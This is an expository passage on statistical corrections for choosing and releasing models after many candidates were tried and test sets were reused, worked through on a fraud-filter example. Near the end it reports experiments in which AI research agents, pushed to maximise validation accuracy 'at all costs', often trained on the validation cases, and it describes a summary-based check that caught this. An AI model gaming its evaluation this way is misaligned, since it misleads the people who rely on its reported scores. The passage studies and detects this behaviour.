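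Zhang and colleagues simulated selection without this correction, using up to 100 independent candidates. All were harmful, with a true change of −0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02. Each candidate took a valid non-inferiority test at the 5% level on 2,048 cases, and the team released any that passed. With 100 candidates, this procedure released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% under the Bonferroni correction. The individual tests still met their 5% level, since a pass rate below 4% per candidate is enough to produce the 97.5% figure over 100 independent tries. Real candidates resemble one another, so an uncorrected search would release harmful ones somewhat less often in practice.

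### Holm's method and fixed-order testing

Holm's method refines Bonferroni for teams that want to approve several candidates at once. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1) and so on. It approves candidates until one fails, then rejects that one and all the rest. Suppose α is 0.05 and four candidates have p-values of 0.006, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.300. Bonferroni compares all four with 0.0125 and approves only the first. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass, and the chance of approving any bad candidate is still at most 5%. Holm's method makes no difference for the fraud filter, because the top candidate is still compared with α/K.

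A team can avoid the division by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It uses development data to rank the candidates, tests them in that order at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It may then release any candidate that passed. The team can release a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Suppose the firm's engineers have five versions of the filter, each cheaper to run than the one before and probably a little less accurate. They could test the versions in order, starting with the most expensive, stop at the first failure, and release the last one that passed. The method suits candidates that differ in a single setting, such as a cut-off or model size. However, a poor candidate early in the order ends the testing before any good ones after it can be tried.

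Learn then Test, a general framework for choosing a component's settings through multiple testing, includes both fixed-order testing and Bonferroni. Zhang and colleagues apply it to model releases and also let a team divide its 5% unequally among candidates. The team could give half to the candidate it favours and split the rest among the others, as long as it decides this before seeing any test results.

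### Why the false discovery rate doesn't fit a release

With many candidates, researchers often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of bad candidates among those approved. The usual procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, is to sort the K p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/K, and approve the first i candidates. This is much more lenient than Bonferroni when many candidates are good.

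That leniency causes trouble if only one candidate goes into use. Suppose 60 of the firm's 100 filters are clearly good enough and 40 fall just short. The approved list will have about 61 filters, so the threshold will be about 61 × 0.05/100, or 3%. Each of the 40 bad filters has a 3% chance of getting onto the list, and on average about one does. One bad filter in 61 is well within a 5% limit, but the chance that the list contains at least one is about 70%. If the firm picks the cheapest filter on the list, and cheaper filters tend to be less accurate, it may well pick a bad one.

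White faced this choice too and controlled the chance of any error, because the aim was to select and use the model that looked best. The false discovery rate works well at an earlier stage, such as deciding which of 500 possible features deserve more work.

### The effective number of candidates

Many of the firm's 100 filters are small variations on each other, and near-copies make nearly the same mistakes. They give luck fewer separate chances. Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of candidates from the correlations ρᵢⱼ between their scores:

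$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

If all candidates are uncorrelated, the K diagonal terms equal 1 and the others equal 0, so the result is K. If there are four candidates, made up of two uncorrelated pairs of identical candidates, eight of the 16 terms equal 1 and the others equal 0, so the result is 16/8 = 2.

The engineers can calculate this from their test results in four steps:

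1. Make a column for each filter, with 1 for every fraud it caught and 0 for every fraud it missed.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Square all 10,000 entries in the resulting table, including the diagonal, and add them up.
4. Divide 10,000 by the total.

If the total is 1,430, the effective number is 7. The best of seven independent candidates is 1.35 standard errors too high on average, so the inflation is about 1.1 points instead of 2.0. The chance that the best of seven reaches 82% by luck is 4.3%, just below the 5% limit, so the firm could now claim that the winner beats 80%.

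The effective number of candidates is an unreliable basis for a release, because very different searches can have the same effective number. If the 100 filters form seven families of near-copies, with no correlation between families, the effective number is 7. If instead every pair of filters has a correlation of 0.37, so that any two disagree on about 20% of frauds, the effective number is again 7. But chance can inflate the best score much more in the second case, because each filter has some noise of its own. When every pair of candidates has correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for the same number of independent candidates.

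| How the 100 filters relate | Effective number | Inflation, points | Chance that the best reaches 82% by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families of near-copies | 7 | 1.1 | 4% |
| Every pair correlated at 0.37 | 7 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Independent | 100 | 2.0 | 46% |

Nikolopoulos's simulations show the same weakness. With 500 strategies in 5 to 100 families of near-copies, the effective number predicted the winner's average score to within 4%. But with one loose family, in which every pair had a correlation of 0.6, the formula gave an effective number of 2.8 and a predicted winning score of 1.34, while the actual average was 2.56. There was a similar gap in tuning XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. A search over 400 settings had an effective number of only 2.9, yet 88% of searches on pure noise ended with a winner that looked significant.

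Converting a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision may be part of the explanation. Nikolopoulos took 1,000 sets of predictions with pairwise correlations of 0.9, which gave an effective number of 1.24. After a threshold turned the predictions into trades, the effective number rose to between 1.7 and 3.3, depending on the threshold, and the best score on the selection data rose from 1.82 to as much as 2.66. A fraud filter also applies a threshold, so its engineers should calculate correlations from the frauds it caught or missed, not from the raw risk scores.

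The effective number gives a rough idea of the inflation. It shouldn't replace K in a Bonferroni correction, because the correction's guarantee no longer holds if the effective number is too low.

### White's Reality Check and Hansen's test

A bootstrap, which imitates new data by resampling the old, can take account of the correlations without boiling them down to one number. White's Reality Check tests the hypothesis that the best candidate is no better than a benchmark. For the fraud filter it would run like this:

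1. For each filter k and fraud i, record the difference f: 1 if only the new filter caught the fraud, −1 if only the incumbent did, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average the differences for each filter to get f̄ₖ, and calculate V = max √n f̄ₖ, where n is the number of frauds.
3. Draw n frauds at random with replacement, using the same draw for every filter, and calculate the new averages f̄ₖ*.
4. Calculate V* = max √n (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ).
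5. Repeat the last two steps several thousand times. The p-value is the share of draws in which V* is at least as large as V.

Subtracting f̄ₖ sets each filter's average lead over the incumbent to zero, so V* measures how far ahead the luckiest filter gets when none is better. Because all filters are scored on the same draws, near-copies get similar results and add little to V*. The engineers don't need to refit any model, which White calls a "somewhat remarkable feature" of the result. Alternatively, they can estimate the covariances between the filters, draw random normal errors with those covariances, and record the largest error each time.

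If frauds come in attacks of five, the engineers should draw whole attacks. For data with a time order, White draws blocks of consecutive periods, with random lengths, to keep the links between neighbouring periods within each block. The p-value is accurate only in large samples, whereas the Bonferroni correction is valid for any sample size if each separate test is exact.

The Reality Check also loses power if the pool contains many poor candidates, because step 4 treats each one as if it were as good as the incumbent. Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each average by its standard error, so that a very noisy candidate can't dominate the maximum, and by giving less weight to candidates that are clearly worse than the incumbent.

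Both tests need the results of every candidate, including any that other people tried. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White expanded an earlier study of 26 trading rules with many more of the kind traders use, and tested them all on 100 years of daily prices for the Dow Jones index. The 26 had presumably survived decades of informal trial and error by traders, so a correction for 26 would have been too small.

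### Two measures from trading

Trading firms search through so many strategies that they have developed measures of their own. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct it both for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Let SR be the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T the number of periods, g₃ the skewness of the returns and g₄ their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Then

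$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

The benchmark SR₀ is the expected highest score among N unskilled strategies. It comes from the approximation Pav uses, with K replaced by N and σ replaced by the standard deviation of the strategies' Sharpe ratios.

Suppose a trader tries 100 independent strategies on five years of daily data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2, or 0.076 per day. The standard error over 1,260 days is about 0.028, so a benchmark of zero would give a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of 0.996. But if none of the strategies has any skill, the best of 100 should still reach about 0.071 per day. Using that as the benchmark gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.56, far short of the usual pass mark of 0.95. That pass mark is strict, requiring a strategy in this example to be about 4.2 standard errors above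 zero, compared with 3.3 under Bonferroni.

The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often, across many splits of the history into halves, the best candidate on one half ranks below the median on the other. To calculate it, analysts cut the history into an even number of blocks, say 16. They find the best candidate on eight blocks, look up its rank on the other eight, and repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. The course text *Backtesting and Validation* teaches a rejection threshold of 0.05.

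This measure can mislead in both directions. If the firm's 100 filters all truly catch 80% of frauds, the winner on one half is equally likely to rank above or below the median on the other half, so the measure comes out near 50% even though the firm could safely release any of them. If a team added 100 hopeless candidates, the winner would almost always rank above the median. The measure is most useful for a team that wants to know whether its way of choosing is better than picking at random.

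Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe a commercial score that combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting, Hansen's test and two other checks. In simulated markets, the score had a 0.989 probability of ranking a strategy with a real edge above one without. The deflated Sharpe ratio alone reached 0.988, so the other four checks added almost nothing to the ranking. On real market data not used to build the score, its rank correlation with later results was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. Few of those strategies seem to have had any edge, so this result is weak evidence either way. The evidence for these combined scores therefore comes from simulations.

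| Method | Use it when | What the team must know about the search |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | releasing one candidate, with any pattern of correlation | the number of candidates, or an upper limit |
| Holm | approving several candidates | every candidate's p-value |
| Fixed order | the candidates have a natural ranking | the full order, fixed in advance |
| False discovery rate | screening ideas for further work | every candidate's p-value |
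| Reality Check, Hansen's test | candidates are similar and share a benchmark | every candidate's result on every case |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | judging a strategy on its returns | the effective number and the spread of the scores |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | judging the way of choosing | every candidate's result in every period |

### Correcting the winner's score as well as its p-value

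The firm can use a corrected test to decide whether to believe that the winner beats 80%, but the finance department also wants to know how many frauds to expect. If the report still gives 82.0%, the budget will be wrong even if the firm made the correct decision.

A simple correction is to subtract the expected inflation from the winner's score, which gives 82.0 − 2.0 = 80.0. This is right if the candidates are equally good and independent. If some are truly better, it subtracts too much, because part of the winner's lead is real.

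James–Stein shrinkage uses the scatter of the scores to judge how much of the lead is real. Let Yₖ be the score of candidate k, Ȳ the average score and Y* the winner's. In the form that Pav uses, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\bar Y+s\,(Y^*-\bar Y),\qquad s=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{(K-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the 100 scores average 79.5% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.8. The sum of squares is 99 and (K − 2)σ² is 98 × 0.64 = 62.7, so s is about 0.37. The winner scored 2.5 points above the average, so its estimate is 79.5 + 0.37 × 2.5, or about 80.4%. If the standard deviation of the scores had been only 0.8 points, s would have been close to zero and the winner's estimate close to the average.

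Pav compared nine estimators in simulated searches for trading strategies, with 10 to 2,500 candidates and up to eight years of data. He tested how well each estimator ranked the winners of different searches by calculating the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between its estimates and the winners' true quality. The correlation was 0.57 for James–Stein, 0.45 for subtracting the expected maximum and 0.15 for the raw score. If one team at a firm has tried 20 filters and another 2,000, comparing their winners by raw score favours the team that tried more.

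The advantage shrinks if the candidates are correlated. When the pairwise correlation was between 0.75 and 0.9, the raw score did best, at 0.32, and James–Stein reached only 0.22. Errors that all candidates share don't affect which one wins, so a correction based on the full standard error removes too much. Pav didn't adjust the estimators for correlation. If the candidates are equally correlated, a natural adjustment is to replace σ² with σ²(1 − ρ), the part of the noise they don't share. If the firm's filters had a correlation of 0.37, the estimate in the example would rise from 80.4% to 81.0%. The adjustment can't remove the shared error, so if the whole test set happens to be easy, every estimate will still be too high.

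Two other estimators in the comparison use the gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's. Pav found them very unstable when that gap was small, as it often is after a long search.

### Running the whole search on data with no signal

All of these corrections assume that each candidate's score is valid. If the data leaks, the result is still false even after a perfect correction for 100 candidates. Nikolopoulos therefore proposes auditing a workflow before trusting it, by running all of it, including data preparation, tuning and the choice of a winner, on artificial data in which there is nothing to find.

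The audit uses five kinds of artificial market. One is pure noise, and others have realistic features that might produce false results in a careless workflow, such as calm and turbulent periods, or prices that bounce between the buying and selling quote. The workflow fails if its chosen strategy does suspiciously well on later data in any of these markets. Nikolopoulos sets the failure threshold from repeated runs on the same kind of artificial data. Those runs should come from a workflow known to be clean, because a leaking workflow would raise its own threshold and be more likely to pass.

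In one case, a neural network traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. It was active on 69% of calm days and 89% of turbulent ones. Much of this difference arose because more variable inputs cross fixed thresholds more often, not because the network had learned when to trade. The same workflow was active on 69% of calm days and 79% of turbulent ones in 30 simulated series with no predictable direction. On real data after 2015, the network's annual return was 0.39 points higher than the return from holding the fund, a difference well within chance (p = 0.93).

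Nikolopoulos designed the audit for trading returns, and other tasks need other kinds of data with no real signal. For the fraud filter, the engineers could shuffle the fraud labels among the payments and repeat the whole search. A filter that blocks 1% of honest payments should then catch about 1% of the payments labeled as fraud. The best of 100 candidates might catch 1.5% on the test set through selection alone, but it should fall back to about 1% on held-out payments that played no part in the choice. If it catches 4% there, the workflow is leaking labels, perhaps by averaging them for each merchant before splitting the data. Shuffling can't detect a feature that already contained the answer, such as a count of later complaints, because it breaks the link between the complaints and the labels.

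Passing the audit doesn't show that a signal is real, and the accompanying test on later data can miss real signals. When Nikolopoulos planted signals in simulations, the test detected strong, frequent ones every time but the weakest, rarest ones only 4.8% of the time, about the rate expected from false alarms. Teams could also tune a workflow until it passes the audit, so Nikolopoulos recommends that auditors keep some settings of the artificial data secret.

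### What to log

Every correction depends on a record of the search, and nobody can reconstruct that record afterwards from the winner. The engineers should save:

- every candidate that anyone scored on the test set, including abandoned ones and mere changes of cut-off or random seed;
- each candidate's result on every case, because averages aren't enough for correlations or a bootstrap;
- the version of the data, the split and the settings, so that somebody else can repeat the score;
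- the time of each score and who saw it;
- the rule for release, when the team fixed it, and every failed attempt.

The results by case take little space. For 100 filters and 2,500 frauds they come to 250,000 yes-or-no values, about 31 kilobytes.

Candidates are easiest to undercount when the search is automated. The optimizer that Santoni and colleagues describe starts with 50 sets of parameters and improves them over 20 generations, so a single run can produce up to 1,000 candidates. Scoring each one by cross-validation reduces overfitting, but the winner is still chosen for having the best of many noisy scores.

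AI agents make the record harder to keep because they choose candidates through long exchanges of messages. In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) describe a system in which agents search for trading signals and store each message in a fixed format with its sender, receiver and stage, so that an auditor can replay the search. The format is a sensible precaution, although they say they haven't stress-tested it. They also split their later data into a "test" period, whose results the evaluating agents may read, and a holdout period, which is off limits to every agent and every decision. Only the holdout is strictly a test set, since the agents' guidance can depend on the results they read from the "test" period.

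If the log is missing, a high guess at the number of candidates is better than none, and it raises the threshold only slightly. Assuming 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the Bonferroni threshold from 3.29 to 3.89 standard errors, a difference of half a point for the fraud filter. A count is enough only if the engineers didn't use earlier scores on the same test set to choose new candidates.

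### One fresh test of one frozen candidate

A simpler alternative is for the engineers to search as much as they like on development data, then freeze one candidate and test it once on unused data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this kept the rate of harmful releases within the 5% target without correction, because a candidate's luck on the development data doesn't carry over to independent data.

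Retesting the chosen candidate requires a second set of labelled cases. Correcting for the number of candidates also requires more cases, because it makes the threshold stricter. For an 80% chance of approving a good candidate, a Bonferroni correction for three candidates requires 1.4 times as many cases as a test of one. The factor is 1.9 for ten candidates, 2.8 for 100 and 3.6 for 1,000.

Suppose the firm has 5,000 fraud cases and wants to show that a filter has a true rate above 80%. It could score all 100 candidates on all 5,000 cases and correct for having picked the best, or it could pick the best on 2,500 cases and test that one on the other 2,500. Which method works better depends on the candidates. The table gives the approximate chance of approving a filter whose true rate is 82%.

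| Approach | One filter at 82%, 99 independent ones at 80% | 100 near-copies, all at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 frauds, Bonferroni | 60% | 60% |
| All 5,000 frauds, Reality Check | 60% | 98% |
| Choose on 2,500, test on 2,500 | 40% | 81% |

When only one filter is good, the split does badly because 2,500 frauds are too few to identify that filter reliably. It ranks first only about half the time. When the filters are near-copies of each other, it doesn't matter which one ranks first, so testing the winner on fresh data beats Bonferroni. The Reality Check does at least as well as the split in both cases because it uses all the data and allows for the correlations between filters.

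The fresh test is therefore useful for its simplicity and validity rather than its power. It needs no count of the candidates, no correlations between them and no log of the search, and it stays valid however the engineers arrived at the candidate. It also gives an unbiased estimate of performance, unless the firm reports the estimate only when the candidate passes. Passing is another form of selection, so the reported estimate is then slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate set of cases for reporting.

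A team can also combine the approaches by freezing a shortlist of three on development data and testing those three on fresh data at α/3. This requires about 40% more cases than testing one, but protects the team if its favourite fails.

The fresh test is better for the payments firm, because new fraud cases arrive every month and the later ones also show the effect of drift. A hospital with 300 cases of a rare disease may wait years for another 300, so it would do better to use all of its cases, keep a complete log and correct for every candidate it tried.

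## What happens when the same test set is used repeatedly

The corrections for selection assume that the engineers chose their 100 candidates without looking at any test scores. In practice, engineers usually choose the next candidate based on earlier scores on the same test set, which is called adaptive reuse. For example, they score a filter, notice that a longer payment history helped, and give the next filter an even longer history. Adaptive reuse can inflate a score much more than picking the best candidate from a fixed list does.

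For a fixed list of k candidates and n test cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of each score, and adding up the failure probabilities covers the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate. The error grows only as √(log k / n). With 2,500 frauds and δ at 5%, the limit is 4.1 points for 100 candidates and 5.1 points for 10,000.

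If each choice depends on earlier scores, the calculation has to cover every candidate the engineers might have built had those scores been different. Mania, Miller and colleagues count these candidates in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). A score on n cases has n + 1 possible values, so k − 1 earlier scores can lead to as many as (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ different candidates. Replacing k with that number makes the limit on the error grow roughly as √(k/n). For 100 candidates the limit is about 39 points, which is too large to be useful to the firm.

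### How feedback alone produces a false gain

Errors may not reach the upper limit of 39 points, but a simple construction using only the scores makes the error grow as √(k/n).

Suppose the firm has two filters, A and B. Each catches 80% of frauds, but they disagree on 500 of the 2,500 test frauds, and on each of those exactly one of them is right. The engineers write rules that use a scrambled version of a payment's ID number to decide which filter handles it. The ID has nothing to do with fraud, so every such rule truly catches 80%. They then take three steps:

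1. Write 100 rules and score each one on the test set.
2. Keep each rule that scores above 80%, and reverse each rule that scores below 80%, so that it picks the other filter every time.
3. Let the 100 rules vote on which filter handles each payment.

On the 500 disputed frauds, a random rule picks the right filter about half the time. The reversals in step 2 make all the luck point the same way, so each rule is now right on about 51.8% of them. The vote adds up these tiny leads. With k rules and m disputed frauds, the majority is right on a share of about

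$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi m}}\right)\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac km}$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the approximation holds if k is much smaller than m. For 100 rules the share is 64%. The combined rule therefore catches 320 of the disputed frauds instead of 250, and its score rises to 82.8%. On new payments it still catches 80%.

| Random rules scored | Score of the best single rule | Score of the majority vote | True rate of both |
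|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.7% | 80.9% | 80% |
| 100 | 81.1% | 82.8% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 81.4% | 87.4% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 81.7% | 90.0% | 80% |

The best single rule shows ordinary selection bias, which grows slowly. The majority vote's score keeps rising until the vote classifies every disputed fraud correctly. A Bonferroni correction for all 101 candidates wouldn't help much, because it sets the threshold at about 82.6% and the vote scores 82.8% on average. Only one of the 101 candidates depended on earlier scores.

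A team that tries 100 small changes, keeps those that raised the test score and combines them is unintentionally doing much the same thing as routing payments by ID number. The team will see a gain on that test set even if none of the changes has any real effect.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, began the formal study of this problem. They proved that a test set can in principle give accurate answers to a number of adaptive questions that grows exponentially with its size, but the method takes far too much computation. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, followed with a practical procedure called Thresholdout. The engineers can do whatever they like with the training data, but they can reach the holdout only through an algorithm:

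1. The engineers submit a filter.
2. The algorithm calculates the filter's score on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two scores are close, it reports only that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added.

(The paper's introduction describes step 4 as returning a noisy training score. This looks like a slip, since the engineers can calculate the training score themselves.)

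Thresholdout defeats the majority vote. Each random rule scores about 80% on both sets, so the engineers learn only that the scores are close and can't tell which rules to reverse. The noise in step 4 gives similar protection when filters overfit. It keeps the answer from depending much on any single case, so the engineers learn about payments in general rather than these 2,500. This is the idea of differential privacy, which researchers first developed to protect people's records in databases. The holdout can check a number of filters exponential in n, provided that the number that overfit is at most of order n².

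A filter that memorises its training data will fail the comparison in step 3 every time and use up that allowance. For such filters, it would make more sense to compare the holdout with development data that the filter wasn't fitted to.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't need noise. If the engineers receive b yes-or-no answers in total, they can end up with at most 2ᵇ different candidates, so the limit for a fixed list applies with 2ᵇ in place of k. Fewer or coarser answers therefore give a tighter limit, however the engineers use them.

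### The Ladder

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, uses one part of the test data for its public leaderboard and the other part for the final ranking. It also limits how often entrants can submit and how many decimal places of their scores they see. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that changes only when a new entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant doesn't learn how close the new entry came.

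With a margin of 1 point, and scores rounded to the nearest point, five successive fraud filters might give this:

| Measured catch rate | Needed to change the board | Board shows |
|---|---|---|
| 78.3% | (first entry) | 78% |
| 78.9% | above 79% | 78% |
| 79.6% | above 79% | 80% |
| 80.7% | above 81% | 80% |
| 81.2% | above 81% | 81% |

The Ladder also stops the majority vote. Once the board shows 80%, a random rule has to score above 81% to change it, and only about one in 80 will. The next random rule would need more than 82%, which is almost impossible. The engineers therefore learn of at most one lucky rule, which is too few for a majority vote.

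Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however entrants try to exploit it. No leaderboard can do better than order √(log k / n). If a leaderboard reports every score, as Kaggle's does, its error can grow with √k. The Ladder achieves its bound by tracking only the best result so far, which is easier than scoring every model accurately. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

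The guarantee is weak for a test set as small as the firm's. With 2,500 frauds, 100 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, the error could still be about 24 points even with the best margin. The case for using the Ladder on small test sets is therefore mostly empirical. In Blum and Hardt's experiments, a deliberate attack quickly ruined the accuracy of Kaggle's board but biased a version of the Ladder only slightly. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest, where little overfitting had occurred, the two boards didn't differ significantly.

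An entrant with several accounts can collect several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts the Ladder needs a test set roughly M times as large to keep the same accuracy. In a firm, each team with its own access to the test set is in effect another account.

### Rankings that replicate and scores that don't

Evidence up to 2019 suggested that repeated use had not made well-known benchmarks worthless, as it would have years ago if ordinary research came close to the worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a 2019 meta-analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions. The meta-analysis compared the public rankings, which entrants could see and react to, with the final rankings on separate data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

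The new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gave similar results. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had seen the most earlier results. They didn't, so the falls probably came mainly from small differences between the old and new images.

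A test set can rank every filter correctly and still overstate each one's catch rate by 5 points. That is fine for a team that only wants the best of several models, but not for the payments firm, which claims that its filter catches at least 75% of frauds.

Mania and colleagues suggest that overfitting to a reused test set is limited because models make similar mistakes. They measured how often pairs of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about the same image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if models of the same accuracy had made their mistakes independently. When models make the same mistakes, scoring another one reveals little new about the test set. By the usual calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score 257,397 models to within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy, if the models are fixed in advance and have typical accuracy. Accounting for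 similarity raises that number about fourfold. Models found by automated searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar.

These results don't transfer easily to small test sets. The firm has 2,500 frauds, a twentieth of the number of images in ImageNet, and even a single filter's score is often off by more than 1 point.

### Tuning 36,000 models

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much a team gains by tuning on the test set. They used eight kinds of neural network on each of five benchmarks. For each network, they split the data randomly 30 times and trained 30 versions on each split, with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate. They picked the version with the best score on separate validation data and the version with the best score on the test set, then compared the test scores of the two. The table shows ranges over the eight networks for three of the benchmarks.

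| Benchmark | Average gain, points | Run-to-run standard deviation, points | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

The average gain was smaller than the run-to-run variation for 20 of these 24 pairs of network and benchmark. In the runs with no gain, both methods nearly always picked the same version. Tuning on the test set also left the rankings unchanged on three of the five benchmarks and swapped one adjacent pair on each of the other two. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 winners on a newer set of images, the advantage of tuning on the test set was too small to distinguish from noise.

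They conclude that researchers should feel free to admit to this kind of tuning, and openness would help readers. But a gain smaller than the run-to-run variation can still do harm. Averaging over several runs shrinks the variation, which goes in both directions, but doesn't remove the gain from tuning on the test set, which is never negative. The fraud filter's lower bound is only 0.6 points above its floor, so an inflation of 1 point would be enough to release a filter that should have failed. Comparisons also become unfair if one team tunes on the test set and another doesn't.

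The experiment also provides little evidence about adaptive reuse, because random search never uses one score to choose the next settings. It mostly measures ordinary selection bias among 30 similar candidates. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods could produce larger gaps, and that their figures cover one search at a time, not years of reuse by many groups.

### Research agents and short prompts

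Bertran and colleagues tested a more adaptive searcher, an AI agent that writes training code, sees its score and tries again. They ran agents based on the large language model Claude Opus on eight tasks, from classifying census records to training a small language model. An "explorer" agent could see its score on a validation set but not the cases in it. Another agent then summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh "reproducer" agent tried to match the explorer's score using only that summary and the training data.

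A 32-token summary is too short to record the quirks of thousands of validation cases. If a reproducer given such a summary does as well as the explorer, the explorer's success probably didn't depend on those quirks. The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry information. The explorers' scores on held-out data also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight tasks.

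This is good evidence that the agents' strategies were general, but the formal guarantee is weak. A prompt of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can still take so many forms that, with 5,000 validation cases, the limit on the error is about 20 points.

A companion experiment gives a more useful guarantee. The explorer received a single bit after each attempt, saying whether the new model had beaten the best so far. It did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. The team fixes a maximum of T queries and K improvements in advance. At the j-th improvement, the number of possible histories is

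$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

because the first attempt always counts as an improvement and the other j − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1. With n validation cases and an equal share δ/K of the failure probability for each improvement, the error is then at most

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KN_j/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50 queries, seven improvements, 5,000 cases and δ at 5%, the limit rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out scores actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

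Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and giving them the validation cases. For several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels, both of which reward memorising. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Often the agent had trained on the validation cases.

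Several conditions changed at once, so the figure doesn't show what the prompt would have done on its own. Training on the validation cases is also a more direct kind of cheating than learning from scores, and the firm can prevent it by keeping the cases away from the agent. The short summaries could also be used to check for overfitting. Checkpoints were flagged when reproducers working from 128-token summaries did clearly worse than the explorer. This caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged only 6 of the other 64.

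### Feedback on several criteria

Leaderboards for language models usually report results on many tasks, and users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that these differences weaken the Ladder's protection. The Ladder works because few submissions can set a new record. If users can weight the tasks however they like, a model can set a record under one weighting but not another, so many more submissions produce feedback.

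Suppose filter A misses 10% of frauds in one region and 90% in another, filter B misses 40% in both, and filter C misses 90% in the first and 10% in the second. B is the best if the regions count equally, A if only the first region counts, and C if only the second counts. If the filters are submitted in the order A, B, C, each sets a record under some weighting, so the leaderboard changes every time.

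With a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the test set has to grow only with log k. But if the number of criteria is at least a certain multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k, as it would if the leaderboard had to score every submission accurately. The √k requirement holds even for the best possible method of giving feedback, and even if the leaderboard shows only the winner.

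Allouah and Duchi then ran an attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attack resembles the majority vote between filters A and B: each random rule sends every question to one of two language models, and a final rule combines the rules that did well. One version of the leaderboard released a score only if it set a new overall record. The other released a submission's results on every task unless an earlier submission did at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. A "false winner" ranks first on the test set but not on held-out questions.

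| Benchmark | False winners, one overall score | False winners, results by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

None of the combined rules ever ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring each submission to improve by a margin reduced the problem, but less so when results were reported by task. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of 0.5 points lowered the false-winner rate to 8.4% when only one score was reported and to 66.8% when results were reported by task. Larger margins also hide some real improvements.

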